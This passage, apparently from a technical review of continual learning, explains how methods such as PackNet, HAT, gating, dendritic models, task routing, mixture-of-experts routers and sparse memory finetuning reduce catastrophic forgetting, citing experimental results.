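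New tasks needed few weights of their own. Pruning 90% of the car task's weights, which left it with 5% of the network, raised its error only from 15.75% to 17.84%. The new tasks relied mostly on the frozen ImageNet features, and all of them involved photographs of objects. A task unlike the earlier ones would benefit less from the old weights and need more new ones.

After the first task, PackNet also freezes the constant terms in every layer, because changing them for later tasks would bring back the overlap. It does the same with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activation using running averages. Giving each task its own constants made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

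Which layers have free weights also matters. Accuracy on the new tasks improved most when VGG-16's convolutional layers could change as well as the fully connected layers at the top. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that the lowest layers hardly needed to change for a second task, but their two tasks were halves of the same small data set. Telling car models apart probably requires finer visual features than classifying ImageNet images does.

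Mallya and Lazebnik also tried pruning whole filters, the units of a convolutional layer, instead of single weights. They could remove only about 30% of units before accuracy on ImageNet fell, and nearly all of these were in the fully connected layers. The error on cars was 34.8% when they pruned filters and 14.0% when they pruned single weights. Reserving single weights fits more tasks into a network because one unit can serve several tasks through different connections.

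### Hard attention to the task

PackNet's trainer decides in advance how much each task keeps. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, had the network learn this along with the task. Their method, HAT, gives each task $t$ a mask over the units of every layer $l$:

$$a_l^t = \sigma(s\,e_l^t), \qquad h_l' = a_l^t \odot h_l$$

Here $e_l^t$ is a list of trainable numbers, one per unit, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the activations position by position. A larger scale $s$ pushes mask values closer to 0 or 1. If a unit has $e = 0.02$, its mask value is about 0.5 when $s$ is 1 and 0.9997 when $s$ is 400. With $e = -0.02$ and $s$ at 400, it is 0.0003. Serrà and colleagues raised $s$ from nearly 0 to 400 during every epoch, so all units start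 half on and gradient descent can adjust the mask before it becomes almost binary.

After each task, HAT updates a cumulative mask that marks every unit any task has used so far:

$$a_l^{\le t} = \max\big(a_l^t,\; a_l^{\le t-1}\big)$$

During the next task, it shrinks the gradient $g_{l,ij}$ of the weight from unit $j$ in layer $l-1$ to unit $i$ in layer $l$:

$$g'_{l,ij} = \Big[1 - \min\big(a_{l,i}^{\le t},\; a_{l-1,j}^{\le t}\big)\Big]\,g_{l,ij}$$

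If both units are protected, the bracket is close to 0 and the weight barely changes. If either unit is free, the bracket is close to 1 and the weight can change. This does not disturb old tasks, because each one switches off every unit it does not use. A weight from a switched-off unit carries no signal for that task, and a weight into one has no effect on the task's output. In each layer, the rule therefore zeroes the products of activations and error signals through which tasks interfere.

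Left alone, the first task would claim most of the network. HAT discourages this by adding a penalty to the loss, proportional to the share of still-free units that the current task uses:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{l,i} a_{l,i}^t\,\big(1 - a_{l,i}^{<t}\big)}{\sum_{l,i}\big(1 - a_{l,i}^{<t}\big)}$$

Suppose earlier tasks use 40 of 100 units, and a new task uses 30 of those and 15 of the other 60. HAT's penalty is then $15/60 = 0.25$. The 30 old units add nothing to the penalty, so it encourages new tasks to reuse old units. HAT can also leave out old units that don't help, which PackNet cannot do because its later tasks use every frozen weight.

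Serrà and colleagues trained networks of 7.1 million weights on eight image data sets in random order, including handwritten digits, faces and traffic signs. They scored each method with a forgetting ratio, on which 0 matches a network trained on all the tasks together and −1 matches random guessing. After eight tasks, plain training scored −0.66, elastic weight consolidation (which penalizes changes to important weights) −0.25, progressive networks −0.11 and HAT −0.06. Progressive networks cannot forget, so their negative score came from dividing the 7.1 million weights into columns that were each too small to learn their task well.

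The near-binary masks need care in training because, as Duan (2024) points out in *HAT-CL*, a random starting value can switch off a unit before its weights have learned anything useful. Starting every mask open, and training the weights before the masks in each epoch, cut the average training time on a toy problem from 338.5 batches to 25. A ResNet trained this way learned CIFAR-10 as five two-class tasks, and its accuracy on every finished task stayed the same to two decimal places.

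Knowing which weights belong to which task also makes it possible to forget a task deliberately. Duan deleted the weights that only the first task used. Accuracy on that task fell from 99.65% to 50%, which is chance for two classes, and accuracy on the other four tasks did not change. But fewer weights can be deleted this way when later tasks reuse more of the earlier task's weights.

### Random subsets of units

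The simplest masks are not learned. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, a study of how people learn two tasks in sequence, describes a network whose connections from the task signal were fixed by hand to excite each hidden unit in one task and inhibit it in the other. This split the hidden layer between the tasks, and the network learned them one after the other without forgetting. An ordinary network developed a similar split by itself, but only when training mixed the two tasks.

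Masse, Grant and Freedman's context-dependent gating (2018) extends this to many tasks. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) describes an external signal that identifies the current task and restricts activity to a sparse set of units, which overlaps only partly with the sets for other tasks. The sets are random and fixed in advance. Unlike HAT, gating alone does not freeze anything, so a new task can overwrite an old one wherever their sets overlap.

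If each task uses a random 20% of the units in every layer, a second task shares about a fifth of the first task's units. It shares a weight only if it uses the units at both ends, so it shares about 4% of the first task's weights. After nine tasks beyond the first, about 31% of the first task's weights have been open to change, and after 99, about 98% have.

*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) replots data from Masse and colleagues in which gating alone did poorly, and worse than methods that penalise changes to important weights. Gating combined with one such penalty beat the other approaches. The two probably help each other because gating reduces the number of tasks that use each weight, and the penalty protects the weights that tasks still share.

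### When the free weights run out

Every method that freezes weights in a network of fixed size eventually runs out of weights to train. In PackNet, the number of free weights falls by the same proportion with each task. HAT freezes a weight only when the units at both ends are protected, so it loses trainable weights slowly at first. When half the units in each layer are protected, a quarter of the weights between layers are frozen, and when 90% are protected, 81% are frozen.

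The number of tasks that fit in one network depends on how difficult they are. With the penalty set for strong compression, HAT could learn handwritten digits with 1% of the network's weights, but CIFAR-100 took 21%. At most four tasks that each needed as many weights as CIFAR-100 would fit if they shared none.

The drawback shows up in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026), which tested 18 methods on recognising 54 kinds of radar signal in ten successive tasks. The table gives the final F1 score, which combines how many signals of each kind the network found with how often its labels were right (100 is perfect). It also gives the average change in the score on earlier tasks between learning them and the end of the sequence. All the methods were told which task each test signal belonged to.

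| Method | Final score, one pass | Final score, five passes | Change on earlier tasks, one pass | Change on earlier tasks, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.2 | 25.3 | −47.3 | −60.9 |
| HAT | 50.3 | 60.6 | −8.7 | −6.6 |
| PackNet | 51.4 | 58.9 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Rehearsal | 59.1 | 67.3 | −7.8 | −13.2 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 62.8 | 68.7 | −6.4 | −12.8 |
| Training on all tasks so far | 68.1 | 73.0 | +9.2 | +1.8 |

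Gradient episodic memory, the best of the 18, stores old examples and alters any update that would raise the error on them. PackNet forgot nothing, as designed, but finished about 8 points behind rehearsal, which did forget. Adding the forgetting back to the final scores gives an estimate of how well each method initially learned a task. With five passes, the unprotected network and the rehearsing network both reached roughly 80 on each new task, and PackNet reached about 59. PackNet was worse at learning new tasks, which a shrinking supply of free weights would cause.

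The settings may have made this worse. Rabie and colleagues tuned each method on a sequence of four tasks, and a pruning fraction that suits four tasks can leave too little of the network free for the last few tasks in a sequence of ten.

The reason HAT forgot is less clear. One possible cause is batch normalisation, because its running averages change with every task and a mask over units does not protect them. Duan's version keeps a separate copy of the batch normalisation layers for each task.

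Reading old weights helped PackNet only a little. Just before training on a new task, it scored 3.9 points higher than an untrained network. This was the highest figure of all 18 methods, though it varied by about 2 points between runs. Because its old weights were frozen, PackNet also could not improve on earlier tasks. In the last row of the table, a network that trained with one pass on all the tasks so far ended up 9.2 points better on earlier tasks than when it first learned them. Some of that gain came from seeing the old examples again, and only some from the new tasks.

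HAT's strong result in 2018 is consistent with its weaker one in 2026 because it was compared with different kinds of methods. None of the methods that Serrà and colleagues compared it with on the eight data sets stored old examples, whereas most of the methods that beat it on the radar signals did. Masking is a stronger candidate when keeping old data is not allowed, but even among methods that store none, Learning without Forgetting scored higher than both HAT and PackNet on the radar benchmark. Rabie and colleagues had to leave both masking methods out of the benchmark's second part, in which the network was not given the task's identity.

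### Memories on separate dendrites

Brains may reserve parts of a neuron, larger than single weights but smaller than whole units, for particular tasks. A neuron receives its inputs through synapses on branching fibres called dendrites, and each branch can respond and change partly on its own. *Emergence of Stable Synaptic Clusters on Dendrites Through Synaptic Rewiring* describes an experiment by Cichon and Gan on the motor cortex of mice, in which learning different movement tasks produced electrical spikes on different branches of the same kind of neuron. When the experimenters disrupted this separation with drugs, the mice could still learn the current task but got worse at one they had learned earlier.

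Sebastian Onasch, Christoph Miehl and colleagues built a neural circuit model from this idea in *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (*Neuron*, August 2026). The paper is about assemblies, groups of strongly connected neurons that fire together and may each store a memory. Real assemblies can overlap, so strengthening the connections of a new one could damage an old one.

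In the model, every excitatory neuron has several dendritic branches, and inhibitory neurons act on each branch separately. Miehl (2025) explained, in a thread about an early version, that the balance of excitation and inhibition at a branch determines whether its synapses strengthen or weaken, and by how much. Inhibitory neurons that signal the current context can therefore switch learning on at one branch and off at the others, so one neuron can belong to several assemblies through different branches. In a network of 400 such neurons, the assemblies that formed on the branches released from inhibition were stable.

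*How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from SyNergy, the Munich research cluster to which one of the modellers belongs, reports that the circuit could recall an assembly from partial input and link assemblies across several brain areas. In a task that combined sight and sound, it told apart stimuli that were ambiguous by sight alone.

The model protects weights from change more finely than HAT does, by branch instead of by whole unit. This resembles PackNet, where a unit can also serve several tasks through different connections. But the model is a simulation, and The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) notes that experiments have yet to confirm the mechanism. The modellers also assumed that the inhibitory neurons signal the current context, which has the same role in the circuit as task identity has in PackNet and HAT.

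## How does the system know which partition to use?

A partition protects old learning only if the system can find it again. PackNet has to apply the right mask, and a progressive network has to read from the right column. In nearly all partitioning experiments so far, the researchers specified which mask or column to use. Otherwise, the system has to use the input to select the partition, which is called routing.

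### Task identity given or inferred

*A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings. In task-incremental learning, every test input comes with its task identity. If one task is classifying dog breeds and another is classifying vehicles, the system is told that a photograph belongs to the dog task and only has to choose a breed. In class-incremental learning, the photograph comes without a task identity, and the system has to choose among all the breeds and vehicles it has learned.

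The class-incremental setting is harder even for a network that forgets nothing. A network that learned the breeds first and the vehicles later never saw a dog and a van in the same stage of training, so it was not trained to separate them. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) proves that an algorithm can learn each task well separately and still fail to distinguish classes from different tasks.

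### Two probabilities multiplied

If every input belongs to exactly one task, the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class $j$ of task $k$ is a product:

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{task } k \mid x)\;\times\;P(\text{class } j \mid \text{task } k, x)$$

Task-incremental learning needs only the factor on the right, which masks such as HAT's protect well. Suppose a system picks the right class 95% of the time when it knows the task, but recognises the task only 60% of the time. If a wrong task always means a wrong answer and the two kinds of error are independent, overall accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.60 = 57\%$. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 55% to 60%. Perfect accuracy within tasks would raise the 57% only to 60%, whereas recognising the task 95% of the time would raise it to about 90%.

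Kim and colleagues' experiments show how large the gap can be. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each and tested every method with and without the task identity. The last column below is accuracy without the task identity divided by accuracy with it, a rough estimate of how often the system found the right task.

| Method | Told the task | Not told | Implied task recognition |
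|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 85.0% | 25.6% | 30% |
| SupSup, which finds a separate sub-network for each task | 91.6% | 34.7% | 38% |
| HAT with a stronger detector of unfamiliar inputs | 94.3% | 54.6% | 58% |
| SupSup with the same detector | 95.3% | 60.2% | 63% |

To classify an image without knowing its task, they ran it through each task's sub-network and chose the class with the highest output across all of them. This works only if the outputs are comparable, but tasks trained separately can produce outputs on different scales. Rescaling each task's outputs using a few stored images raised the third method's accuracy from 54.6% to 58.0%.

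### Recognising a task and noticing the unfamiliar

To the sub-network for dog breeds, a photograph of a van is an unfamiliar input. Detecting such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection, and Kim and colleagues prove that it is closely tied to recognising the task. Suppose each task $k$ has a detector that outputs $p_k(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ belongs to the task. Dividing by the total turns these separate estimates into a choice among tasks:

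$$P(\text{task } k \mid x) = \frac{p_k(x)}{\sum_{i} p_i(x)}$$

The error in recognising the task shrinks to zero as the detectors' errors do. The reverse also holds, because a system that recognises tasks reliably already contains a good detector for each one. Good class-incremental accuracy therefore requires good detection, even if the designer didn't build a detector.

The formula also shows why long sequences of tasks are difficult. Suppose the right detector outputs 0.9 and every other detector outputs 0.1. With two tasks, the right one gets a probability of 0.9. With ten tasks it gets 0.5, and with 20 it gets 0.32, although no detector has become worse.

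CSI, the stronger detector in the table, trains each task's model with rotated copies of its images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. Kim and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a detector scores a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one. For HAT on the 20 tasks, replacing the weaker detector with CSI raised this probability from 75.4% to 86.5%, and accuracy when the system wasn't told the task rose from 25.8% to 54.6%. CSI also improved classification within each task, but judging by the table, better task recognition seems to account for most of the gain in accuracy.

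Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that an ordinary detector is still the wrong tool, because it separates a task from everything else in the world, whereas a continual learner only has to separate it from the other tasks it has learned. In their example, inputs from tasks A and B both follow bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 for A and 0.1 for B. An ordinary detector for task A scores an input of 0 higher than an input of 1, because 0 is more typical of A. But an input of 0 is ten times likelier under B than under A, while an input of 1 is practically impossible under B, so 1 is much stronger evidence for A. The better score is the ratio of the two likelihoods. Estimating it requires some stored examples from the other tasks, so their method gives up one advantage of partitions.

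The 2023 paper by Kim and colleagues adds a guarantee that class-incremental learning is learnable if training never damages the model for an old task and if detecting unfamiliar inputs is itself learnable. Learnable here means that the error approaches the best possible as the number of examples grows. The guarantee does not cover streams with blurred boundaries between tasks.

### A key computed from the input

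The simplest way to choose a partition is to calculate it. Loxley suggested using a hash function, like the one in Albus's controller, to turn the dragonfly's starting position, or the features of the image around it, into a partition number for the whole video. The system would then choose a partition once per task instead of once per frame.

A key of this kind needs no training, so it cannot be forgotten. But unrelated tasks can receive the same partition, just as Albus's cells could share a memory location. If a hash function spreads eight tasks at random over 128 partitions, the chance that at least two share a partition is about 20%, and with 20 tasks it is about 79%. A record of which partitions are taken would prevent these collisions, but two dragonflies that start in the same place and then fly in different directions would still produce the same key.

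An ordinary hash function scatters similar inputs, so if the system hashes image features, a slight change in brightness could send a known task to an empty partition. Hashing therefore suits tasks whose input contains an exact label, such as a customer number or the name of a programming language.

### A detector for each task

Another method trains one small recogniser per task. An older system called Expert Gate uses autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder is better at rebuilding the kind of input it trained on, so the system chooses the task whose autoencoder makes the smallest error. In Kim and colleagues' comparison on handwritten digits learned two at a time, Expert Gate reached 43.2% accuracy, while HAT reached 81.9% by choosing the highest output.

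Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had much more success with the same idea in *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents*. They froze Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, and trained add-on modules in three stages, on mathematics, science and code. For each stage, they also trained an autoencoder with about 2.75 million weights to rebuild the frozen model's internal representation at the end of a prompt.

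At test time, the system uses the modules for the autoencoder with the smallest error, if that error is below the autoencoder's threshold. Yu and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of a sample from that autoencoder's own stage. If every autoencoder rejects the prompt, the frozen model answers alone. After all three stages, the system chose the right modules for 98.0% of mathematics questions, 96.4% of science questions and 91.6% of coding problems. It rejected the rest and sent none to the wrong modules.

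Wrongly rejecting an input lowered accuracy only slightly on the coding test, where the frozen model that the system falls back on scored 72.0% and the full system 74.2%. But mathematics, science and code are easy to tell apart, especially for a language model trained on a great deal of all three. Handwritten digits learned in pairs are much more alike, and Expert Gate had no comparable pre-trained representation to draw on.

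### Learned routers

A mixture of experts replaces the separate detectors with one trained router. The experts are sub-networks that each handle some of the inputs. When a trainer adapts a frozen language model to a sequence of tasks, they are usually adapters, each of which adds a correction to the output of a frozen layer $F$. Liu, Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *CP-MoE*, give the standard form, which apart from a scaling constant is

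$$\tilde F(x) = F(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{top}(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad g(x) = \text{softmax}(xW)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $W$ holds the router's weights. The softmax turns the router's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The sum includes only the few highest-scoring experts. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so no one has to define the tasks, and related inputs can share an expert.

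The router is itself a network with shared weights, so it can forget. Training it on task B changes its scores for inputs from task A. If A's inputs then go to an expert that learned B, the system gives wrong answers even if A's expert has not changed.

Load balancing adds another difficulty. A router often sends most inputs to a few experts, so designers add a penalty that is smallest when all the experts receive equal shares. This makes good use of the hardware, but in sequential training all the current inputs may come from one task. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty can then push these inputs to experts that specialise in something else and damage those experts.

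Their remedy is a temporary expert, a new adapter that CP-MoE trains briefly at the start of each task while every other weight stays fixed. CP-MoE compares this adapter's representations with those of the permanent experts and biases the router towards the experts whose representations match. The path of the adapter's weights during this warm-up also indicates which weights matter for the new task, and CP-MoE uses this to guide a penalty on changes to the permanent experts. It then discards the temporary adapter, so the system does not grow. Liu and colleagues report less forgetting than with other mixture-of-experts methods on a sequence of language tasks and on questions about images.

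### Stored prototypes

The router in Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026), in *CaLLM*, has no trainable weights. It runs a batch of prompts through a frozen language model and averages the final-layer activations into one vector. Each adapter has a stored vector of the same kind, its prototype. The router finds the prototype closest in direction to the new vector and applies one of three rules during training:

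- If the distance is below a threshold, it reuses that adapter and moves its prototype halfway towards the new vector.
- If the distance is above the threshold and there is room for another adapter, it creates one, with the new vector as its prototype.
- If there is no room, it takes over the adapter with the fewest uses and overwrites it.

The language model stays frozen, so an old prompt always produces the same vector, but the prototypes can still move. Each reuse halves the weight of all earlier batches, so after five reuses the first batch accounts for only 1/32 of the prototype. A task that changes gradually could pull a prototype away from its earliest examples.

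Celik and colleagues tested CaLLM on eight very different tasks in sequence, including science questions, code completion and arithmetic. Its average final score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for the frozen model alone and 0.16 for a single adapter trained on all the tasks in turn. CaLLM fell below the frozen model on only one task, judging the stance of Chinese texts. They then limited the number of adapters.

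| Adapters allowed | How the router grouped the eight tasks | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | One adapter per task | No loss |
| 6 | Two arithmetic tasks shared an adapter | Slight dip |
| 4 | One adapter took question answering, stance and arithmetic | −0.19 |
| 2 | The tasks merged into one adapter | −0.25 |

Sharing an adapter did little harm when the tasks were related and a lot when they were not. But when small chunks from all eight tasks arrived in random order, four adapters did best (an average score of 0.42, against 0.39 for eight) because tasks that shared an adapter kept returning, which acted as rehearsal. Celik and colleagues did not repeat this test with different random seeds, so the small difference may be due to chance.

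CaLLM's routing problem is also easier than the class-incremental one. CaLLM routes a group of prompts from the same task as a unit, so the router doesn't have to work out which prompts belong together, and the peculiarities of each prompt average out. Kim and colleagues found that an earlier image method, iTAML, depended heavily on similar grouping. When it had to identify the task from one image at a time, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks was 33.5%. Celik and colleagues leave open whether their router would group prompts that pose the same task in different languages.

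### Clear routing with conflicting gradients

A router may fail to protect the weights even if it divides the inputs cleanly. In *PRISM*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) trained three image-and-text models on six tasks in sequence. Each model had four experts, and the router sent each input to one of them. The routing looked well divided, with each task sending between 54% and 99.5% of its inputs to a single expert, compared with 25% under an even split.

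For each pair of tasks, Wu and colleagues then compared the two tasks' training gradients inside the expert that the pair used most. Of the 45 comparisons, 43 gave a cosine similarity of zero or less, and the lowest was −0.34. Values close to zero are nearly harmless, so the count of 43 probably overstates the conflict.

To check whether changes in the router caused the forgetting, they also froze the router in one model after the first task, so that each input kept going to the same expert. By the end, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 7.1 when the router could change. Most of the loss must therefore have come from changes inside the experts.

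They explain this with a short proof. Suppose that, within one expert, every example from task 1 pushes a weight up and every example from task 2 pushes it down. The router can only multiply each example's gradient by a number that is zero or positive, so it can weaken a push but cannot reverse it. As long as both tasks train the expert, their total gradients conflict. A multiplier of exactly zero removes the push, so the conflict disappears if task 2 never trains task 1's expert. That could not happen for all the tasks here, because with six tasks and four experts, some had to share. Most tasks also sent some of their inputs to other experts.

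PRISM, Wu and colleagues' method, leaves the experts shared and protects their weights directly. It records the gradient directions that earlier tasks used in each expert and removes those directions from later updates, much like the safe direction in the three-feature example. With the weights protected this way, the router mainly determines how much of each expert's capacity a task uses. In the main test, on a model with seven billion weights, the average loss on earlier tasks was 2.2 points, compared with 12.1 for a method that relied on routing alone.

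### Separate experts for each stage

Yu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, because separating the experts eliminated forgetting. They compared four versions of their system after all three stages. In the shared versions, every stage trained the same router and experts. In the isolated versions, they gave each stage its own router and experts and froze them when the stage ended. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best earlier accuracy, in percentage points.

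| Router and experts | Experts | Forgetting | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all stages | One | 26.0 | 52.7% |
| Shared by all stages | Four | 30.5 | 51.8% |
| Separate for each stage | One per stage | 1.1 | 70.2% |
| Separate for each stage | Four per stage | 0.0 | 73.9% |

The results in the shared rows are consistent with those of Wu and colleagues. Forgetting was slightly higher with four experts and a router to choose between them than with one expert. With four shared experts, mathematics accuracy fell from 59.8% to 25.8%, below the frozen model's 30.4%.

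The isolated rows differ because the old experts received zero gradients in later stages, which left them unchanged and ruled out gradient conflict. The remaining 1.1 points in the third row arose because the science stage left that version slightly worse at science than the frozen model had been. The measure counts this as forgetting, although nothing was overwritten.

Zero forgetting therefore requires that later training leave the old experts unchanged and that old inputs still reach them. Freezing the router, as Wu and colleagues did, can ensure only the second condition. Yu and colleagues' system met both, because it froze each group of experts and its autoencoders kept separating the three subjects. If the tasks were more alike, old inputs would sometimes reach the wrong group, and accuracy would fall even though no weight had changed.

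The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect on average accuracy. After the first stage, when nothing could yet have been forgotten, the isolated version with four experts already scored 73.1% and the shared version 66.9%. The isolated version scored higher because it fell back to the frozen model on coding and science questions instead of using modules trained only on mathematics.

### When a router should stop learning

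*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem mathematically for models that compute weighted sums of features. In each round, one task arrives at random from a fixed pool, and a router sends its examples to one expert. That expert's weights move to the nearest values that fit the examples, as in the repeated projections described earlier. The router learns from a loss that penalises large changes to the chosen expert's weights, which encourages it to send similar tasks to the same expert. It also learns from a load-balancing penalty.

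Li and colleagues prove that, with enough experts and after enough rounds, the system very probably settles into a stable assignment of tasks to experts. Adding more experts than this requires only lengthens the period of trial and error beforehand. If there are sufficiently more experts than tasks, each expert specialises in one task and its weights stop changing, so later rounds cause no further forgetting. If there are fewer experts than tasks, each expert takes a cluster of similar tasks, and some forgetting remains within the cluster.

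The router has to stop training once the experts have specialised. By then the experts no longer change and already fit their data, so load balancing is the only part of the router's loss that still has an effect, and it slowly evens out the scores. In the analysis, $\sigma_0$ measures how much the tasks vary. The gap between the right expert's score and a wrong one's is at first about $\sigma_0^{0.75}$ and later shrinks to at most about $\sigma_0^{1.75}$, while the random noise added for exploration is about $\sigma_0^{1.25}$. If $\sigma_0$ is 0.01 and constant factors are ignored, the gap is ten times larger than the noise at first and ten times smaller at the end. The noise then determines which expert is chosen, and inputs go to the wrong one.

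One simulation ran 2,000 rounds with six tasks in three clusters. With a router that stopped learning, forgetting rose during the early rounds and then fell almost to zero. With a router that kept learning, forgetting swung up and down. Experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

This result is consistent with the small effect of freezing the router in PRISM, because Wu and colleagues froze theirs after one task out of six, before the experts could have specialised in the other five. Li and colleagues' setting is also easier than a single pass through a sequence. Each task's data contain a signal that identifies the task, and every task recurs, so an expert that trained on the wrong data early has later chances to recover.

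## Does separation reduce forgetting in large language models?

Developers pretrain a language model on a mixture of web pages, books and code. This works like interleaved training, because the different kinds of material are mixed throughout. When they later teach the model medicine, Swahili or last month's news, they train it mostly on that material, so the model learns in sequence, as McCloskey and Cohen's network did when it moved from the ones addition facts to the twos.

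Mixing old text back into training reduces forgetting, but *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (Owodunni and Kumar, 2025) points out that developers tend not to release their pretraining data. Developers themselves have the data, but according to *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), models now go through so many rounds of training that rehearsing all of them has become delicate and wasteful.

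### What full fine-tuning and LoRA change

Full fine-tuning continues gradient descent on all the model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. Apart from a scaling constant, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. At rank 16, $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, so LoRA trains only 32,000 numbers. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning changed about 494 million weights in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, and LoRA about 9 million.

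Training fewer weights does not by itself reduce overlap. The correction $BA$ acts on every token of every input, so training it on medical questions also changes the answers to questions about cooking. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives an exact expression for the disturbance at one layer. Let each row of $K$ list the activations that enter the layer for one old input, and split the weight change $D$ into perpendicular input directions $v_j$ with strengths $\sigma_j$. The total squared change in the layer's outputs for the old inputs is then

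$$\|KD\|^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\|Kv_j\|^2$$

The sum depends on how strongly the old inputs point along the changed directions, as in the interference formula, and much less on how many directions change. A change along one direction that all old inputs share can do more harm than a change along hundreds that they never use. LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), which proposes a Google framework for consolidating memories, warns that repeated updates of either kind often end in catastrophic forgetting.

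### Memory layers

Lin and colleagues used a type of layer in which most inputs touch different weights. A memory layer contains a large pool of slots, each with a key $K_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are both lists of trainable numbers. The layer turns the activations $x$ at a token into a query $q(x)$, finds the slots whose keys match it best, and mixes their values:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top}(x)} s_i(x)\,v_i, \qquad s(x) = \text{softmax of } K_i\cdot q(x) \text{ over the slots in top}(x)$$

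A gate that depends on $x$ then rescales the result. The layer builds each key from two halves to avoid comparing the query with every key. About a thousand of each half give a million keys.

The model had 1.3 billion weights in 22 layers. In layer 12, a memory of one million slots replaced the usual feedforward network, which processes each token separately. The memory had four heads, which are parallel lookups with their own queries, and each head read 32 slots per token. By Lin and colleagues' count, a token used about 33,000 value weights in this layer, compared with 50 million in the feedforward network.

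If training changes only the values, the memory is a weighted sum of fixed features, like Loxley's dragonfly tracker. The scores $s_i(x)$ are the features, and all but 32 in a million are zero. The overlap between two tokens is the sum of $s_i(x)\,s_i(x')$ over the slots both read. The keys and all the layers below the memory stay frozen, so an old input always reads the same slots. If none of its tokens reads a changed slot, the model's output for that input stays exactly the same.

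### Choosing which slots to change

Inputs do not spread their reads evenly over the pool. Some slots probably help with syntax or other general features of text, so nearly every input reads them. A batch of 64 short sentences makes up to half a million reads and is certain to include such slots. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot by how specific it is to the current batch:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{|\{b\in B : c_b(i)>0\}|+1}$$

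Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch reads slot $i$, $B$ is a set of 1,000 background batches of ordinary web text, and $c_b(i)$ is the same count for batch $b$ in $B$. The formula, known as TF-IDF, comes from document search, where it picks out words that are common in one document and rare in others.

Suppose a slot receives 0.1% of the current batch's reads. If all 1,000 background batches also read it, its score is $0.001 \times \log(1001/1001)$, which is zero. If only nine of them read it, the score is $0.001 \times \log(1001/10)$, or about 0.0046. The method updates only the values of the highest-scoring slots. For single facts, updating 500 slots, or 0.05% of the pool, was enough.

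Because the background counts stay fixed during fine-tuning, the score protects what the model needs for ordinary text but gives no special protection to facts learned earlier in the same stream.

### A thousand new facts

Lin and colleagues turned 1,000 questions from the TriviaQA data set into statements and taught them to the model one after another. Each batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact. This is a hard test because the training data are narrow and change abruptly, much as they would if a model learned from individual users' messages.

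Performance on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions used to measure forgetting, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. In a second test, the models learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia articles, one passage per step. All three methods could reach the same score on questions about the passages, but the sparse method again forgot much less.

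The percentages are drops from a low starting score, because the small model could answer few of the questions to begin with. The ordinary model scored 0.14 on NaturalQuestions, on a scale from 0 to 1, in runs whose learning rate was too small to change anything. A drop of 89% from there leaves about 0.02, and a drop of 71% leaves about 0.04.

The choice of optimiser also contributed to the gap. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, for the other two, because each method worked best that way. AdamW is poorly suited to sparse updates because its momentum can keep moving a slot after the slot's gradient has dropped to zero, and its weight decay shrinks the values in unused slots, just as it does in unused partitions. The sparse method forgot less than the others even when all three used AdamW, and switching it to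 plain gradient descent reduced its forgetting further.

With plain gradient descent, LoRA also forgot less, but it learned less too. At the setting where it learned most, it scored 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method. Its score on NaturalQuestions fell from 0.14 to 0.09, a loss of about a third instead of 71%. The sparse method still has an advantage, but the headline figures compare the methods at a level of learning that LoRA reaches only by forgetting much more.

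### Shared reading and separate writing

Lin and colleagues then tried two other rules for choosing which slots to update. When they updated every slot that a batch read, the model learned the facts about as well, but the forgetting came back. Choosing the most-read slots without comparing them with ordinary text also caused more forgetting. With only 50 slots, the model using that rule also fell further behind in learning the new facts.

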